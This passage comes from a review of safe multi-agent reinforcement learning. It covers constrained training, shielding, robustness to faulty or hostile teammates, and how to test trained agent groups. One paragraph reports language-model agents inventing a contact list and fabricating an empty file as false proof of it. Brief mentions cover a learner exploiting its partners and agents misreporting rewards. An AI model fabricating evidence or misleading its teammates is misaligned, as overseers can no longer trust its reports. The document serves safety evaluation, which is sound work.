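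Exact updates are impractical. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600, so a total policy change of 0.0001 adds almost 4 to the bound. The algorithm would also have to check every state. The version for neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, uses the average policy change over sampled states and linear approximations of reward and cost. If an update breaks a limit, which can happen, the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the cost.

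The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, extends a PPO-style update with a multiplier for each limit. It is simpler and usually faster, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it doesn't guarantee that hard safety constraints will be met.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots in which separate agents control different parts of one body. Both soon brought costs close to zero. No method earned more reward than HAPPO, an unconstrained algorithm that often broke the limits.

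### Costs that belong to the whole team

In Gu's model, each cost depends on the state and one agent's own action. But if three robots push a package into an obstacle, the cost depends on their combined actions. Penalizing them all equally also discourages the robot that was pushing in the right direction, so credit assignment is a problem for costs as well as rewards.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost among the agents in proportion to their influence, using the derivatives of a simulator to calculate how strongly each agent's action affected the violation. If the influences are in the ratio 3:1:1, the agents receive 60%, 20% and 20% of the cost. The method ignores the direction of the influence, so a robot that steers the package away from the obstacle can receive as much of the cost as one that steers towards it.

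These are the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training seeds:

| Method | Reaches the goal | Never touches the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MACPO's theoretical guarantee did not help in these tests. SafeDiSTL was much safer than MAPPO but reached the goal far less often. Its average return was only 6% lower, so the reward barely reflected the gap in reaching the goal. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate of safe success fell to 3.5%, which was still the highest of any method. Zheng and colleagues chose the tasks and ran the older methods themselves, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to SafeDiSTL.

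### Why individual limits don't bound the group

Suppose ten agents each leak customer data in 1% of episodes. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in an episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. With 100 agents, it is 63%. To keep the chance at 1% for the group of ten, each agent could leak in no more than about 0.1% of episodes.

If the agents always fail together, the chance of at least one leak is 1%, but any leak involves all ten. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance could be from 1% to 10%.

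Correlated errors do the most damage when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. If three agents check a program and each misses 10% of faults, together they miss 0.1% of faults when their errors are independent, but 10% when their blind spots are identical. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

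The report recommends using different models and hiding each agent's first answer from the others. But different models can still share a mistake. In one public experiment, four agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented. Another had created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took this as proof that the list existed.

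All these calculations assume that the tester measured each agent's failure rate inside the group. Rates from solo tests don't bound the group's risk. Two cars that each cross an empty junction safely can collide if both cross at once.

A limit on a shared resource also has to be divided among the agents. If ten agents share a server that can run 100 jobs at once, limiting each agent to 100 jobs could still let them overload it. Limiting each to ten prevents overload, but leaves 80 places empty when only two agents are busy. Limiting each agent's average use can still allow overload, because all ten may need the server at the same moment.

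Agents can learn to divide a resource according to need. Zheng and colleagues simulated six city regions that send traffic through a shared centre with a limit of about 8,786 vehicles. Equal shares would allow each region 1,464 vehicles, even when one had far more traffic than the rest. Agents trained with SafeDiSTL instead learned when to let cars through. The centre was over its limit for 0.3% as long as with MAPPO, and vehicles completed 71.4% as many trips. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced violations about as much, but completed only 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips as MAPPO.

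### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agents can take them. To build one, a designer needs a model of which states can follow each joint action. An algorithm first removes the unsafe states. It then repeatedly removes any state from which the agents can't be sure of avoiding the removed ones, until there are no more to remove. The shield allows only joint actions that keep the agents in the remaining states.

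Good rewards don't remove the need for safety constraints. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single agent that, without a shield, learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

A single shield can check the agents' joint action only if it controls all of them at run time. If two robots face a narrow doorway and each can go or wait, they collide only if both go. A central shield blocks only that combination. Separate shields, designed without assumptions about the other robot, have to make both wait, so neither ever gets through.

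*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. A contract is a set of rules, one for each agent, that together guarantee safety. If one rule is "robot 2 always waits", robot 1's shield can let robot 1 go. An algorithm checks possible contracts before training, and the agents then learn which of the approved ones earns the most reward. In the largest problems, the algorithm considered up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390.

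In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The safety rule requires the runner to always have a way back. Without contracts, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, since the others might step off their plates. In this and two other environments, separate shields without contracts could not enforce the chosen rule.

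The guarantee holds if the model includes everything that can happen, each agent can tell from its own observations which actions its shield allows, and the contract changes only between episodes.

Partial observation makes the second condition harder to meet. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested shields for agents that can't communicate and see only nearby cells of a crowded four-by-four grid. The agents picked at random from the actions their shields allowed:

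| Agents and range of view | Shield | Collision | No action guaranteed safe | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| Two, one cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Two, one cell | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Three | None | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Three, one cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Three, one cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Three, two cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

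The cautious shield often kept agents from moving. The permissive one worked well for two agents, but with three it often couldn't guarantee that any action was safe. A designer has to decide in advance what the agents should do in that case.

Because the agents acted at random, these figures don't show how much reward a trained team would lose. Yang and Yoshida also trained Q-learners on a smaller grid. Learners with only a collision penalty still collided occasionally, while shielded learners never did. Those with the permissive shield reached their targets most often.

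### Faulty and hostile teammates

Contracts make agents depend on each other. If robot 2 breaks its rule and enters the doorway, robot 1's shield won't prevent a collision. Separate shields that make both robots wait would protect robot 1 even then. A designer therefore has to weigh the extra reward from contracts against the chance that a teammate will malfunction.

Developers can also train a team with simulated faults. If an adversary disrupts the agents constantly, they may become too cautious to do their job well. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two learners to the team's training. The Switcher decides when a fault happens and which agent it affects. The other learner chooses the faulty agent's actions, which can be random or as harmful as possible.

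The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction. If a malfunction would lower the team's return by 3 at a road junction and by 0.2 on an open road, a penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile only at the junction. In a simulated traffic task, the Switcher concentrated malfunctions at junctions and at points where cars enter or leave.

Mguni and colleagues report performance gains of up to 116.7% in StarCraft battles and 44.6% in a foraging task. They also report fewer failures when the faults in testing differed from those in training. Their convergence proof covers value tables and linear functions, but not the neural networks used in these experiments.

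Other methods protect agents that learn by exchanging estimates over a network. They typically assume that an attacker can alter at most F of the messages, and the protection can fail above that limit. For example, if an agent takes the median of five reports, an attacker who controls two of them can't push the result outside the range of the honest three, but an attacker who controls three can set it to anything.

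*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) presents a method that still converges to the optimal values when an attacker alters messages on a limited number of links. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a similar defence on ten agents that have to form a circle, with attacks on one or two links. The defence ended with higher rewards than the other methods tested.

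These guarantees assume that the agents are honest and only the links between them are under attack. A hostile agent can also misreport its rewards, and the Q-learning paper notes that the honest agents then generally can't work out their true average reward. Defences against one kind of attack may also fail against a new one, as KataGo's did.

### Testing a trained group

Reid and colleagues warn of a "single-agent evaluation gap": agents that pass individual tests can still behave badly together. Their report is about agents built on language models and doesn't claim to cover other kinds of reinforcement learning, but the same gap appears there. Developers can look for such failures with a combination of six tests:

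| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several training seeds | Results that depend on luck in training | Flaws that every run shares |
| Unfamiliar partners | Conventions that only the original team knows | Problems with kinds of partner not in the test |
| A trained adversary | Weaknesses that an opponent or a hostile teammate can exploit | Weaknesses that the adversary fails to find |
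| Partners that keep learning | Manipulation of partners, or partners learning to exploit the group | Changes that take longer than the test |
| Different group sizes | Overload, idle agents and shields with no safe action | Effects at sizes nobody tried |
| Measures of harm to outsiders | Collusion, and risks shifted to other people | Harm that nobody thought to measure |

Safety tests need several training seeds. In the package task with two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate of safe success averaged 16.2% over six seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.0 percentage points, so a single run could have given a much higher or lower rate. Each run also needs enough test episodes. A group that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. So 300 episodes without a failure are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1%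 takes about 3,000.

Cross-play is a useful first test of how agents handle unfamiliar partners, and Melting Pot supplies background agents for mixed-motive games. The test partners should also include the people or AI agents that will use the system. Reid and colleagues note that a service built for human customers may end up dealing with the customers' AI agents.

**Adversaries.** The tester freezes the group and trains an attacker against it, first as an opponent and then in place of a team member. Retraining one agent at a time isn't enough, as the example of the file that takes two keys to open showed. The tester should vary the environment too. Samvelyan found that the most revealing pair of opponent and environment may include neither the opponent nor the environment that is most revealing on average. If the attack fails, the tester should report how much training the attacker had.

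**Learning partners.** The tester again freezes the group but lets its partners learn to increase their own rewards. The results should include the partners' returns, which in the case of M-FOS revealed that it exploited its partners. If the owner plans to retrain the group on records of its interactions, the test should include that retraining.

**Group size.** The test should cover the largest group the developer plans to run, and sizes above and below it. Results from small groups may not hold for larger ones. Adding a third agent left Yang and Yoshida's permissive shield without a safe action in 41% of runs.

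Before seeing the results, the tester should choose how to measure the trained group's effects on outsiders. Examples are the prices customers pay, crashes among all vehicles on the road, and other users' cancelled jobs. The tester should compare each measure with its value in the same setting without the trained group, since some crashes, for example, would have happened anyway.

Some failures appear only when two conditions change together, such as an unfamiliar partner in a larger group. Testing every combination of five seeds, four kinds of partner and three group sizes, at 300 episodes each, takes 18,000 episodes. That requires little compute in a grid world but a lot for teams of language models, whose developers may have to test only the riskiest combinations.

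An organisation that controls every agent can run all six tests. One whose agents will meet other companies' agents in a shared marketplace usually can't freeze or retrain those other agents, so the marketplace's rules would have to require that copies be available for testing. On the open internet, an organisation may not know which agents its own will meet. Reid and colleagues recommend distrusting unknown agents there by default, and containing and verifying every interaction.

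They also recommend continuing evaluation after deployment, with logs that record each agent's actions and messages under a unique identity. Even with complete logs, it may not be possible to identify one agent as the cause, because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. In such cases, they conclude, investigators can attribute the failure only to the participating agents as a group.
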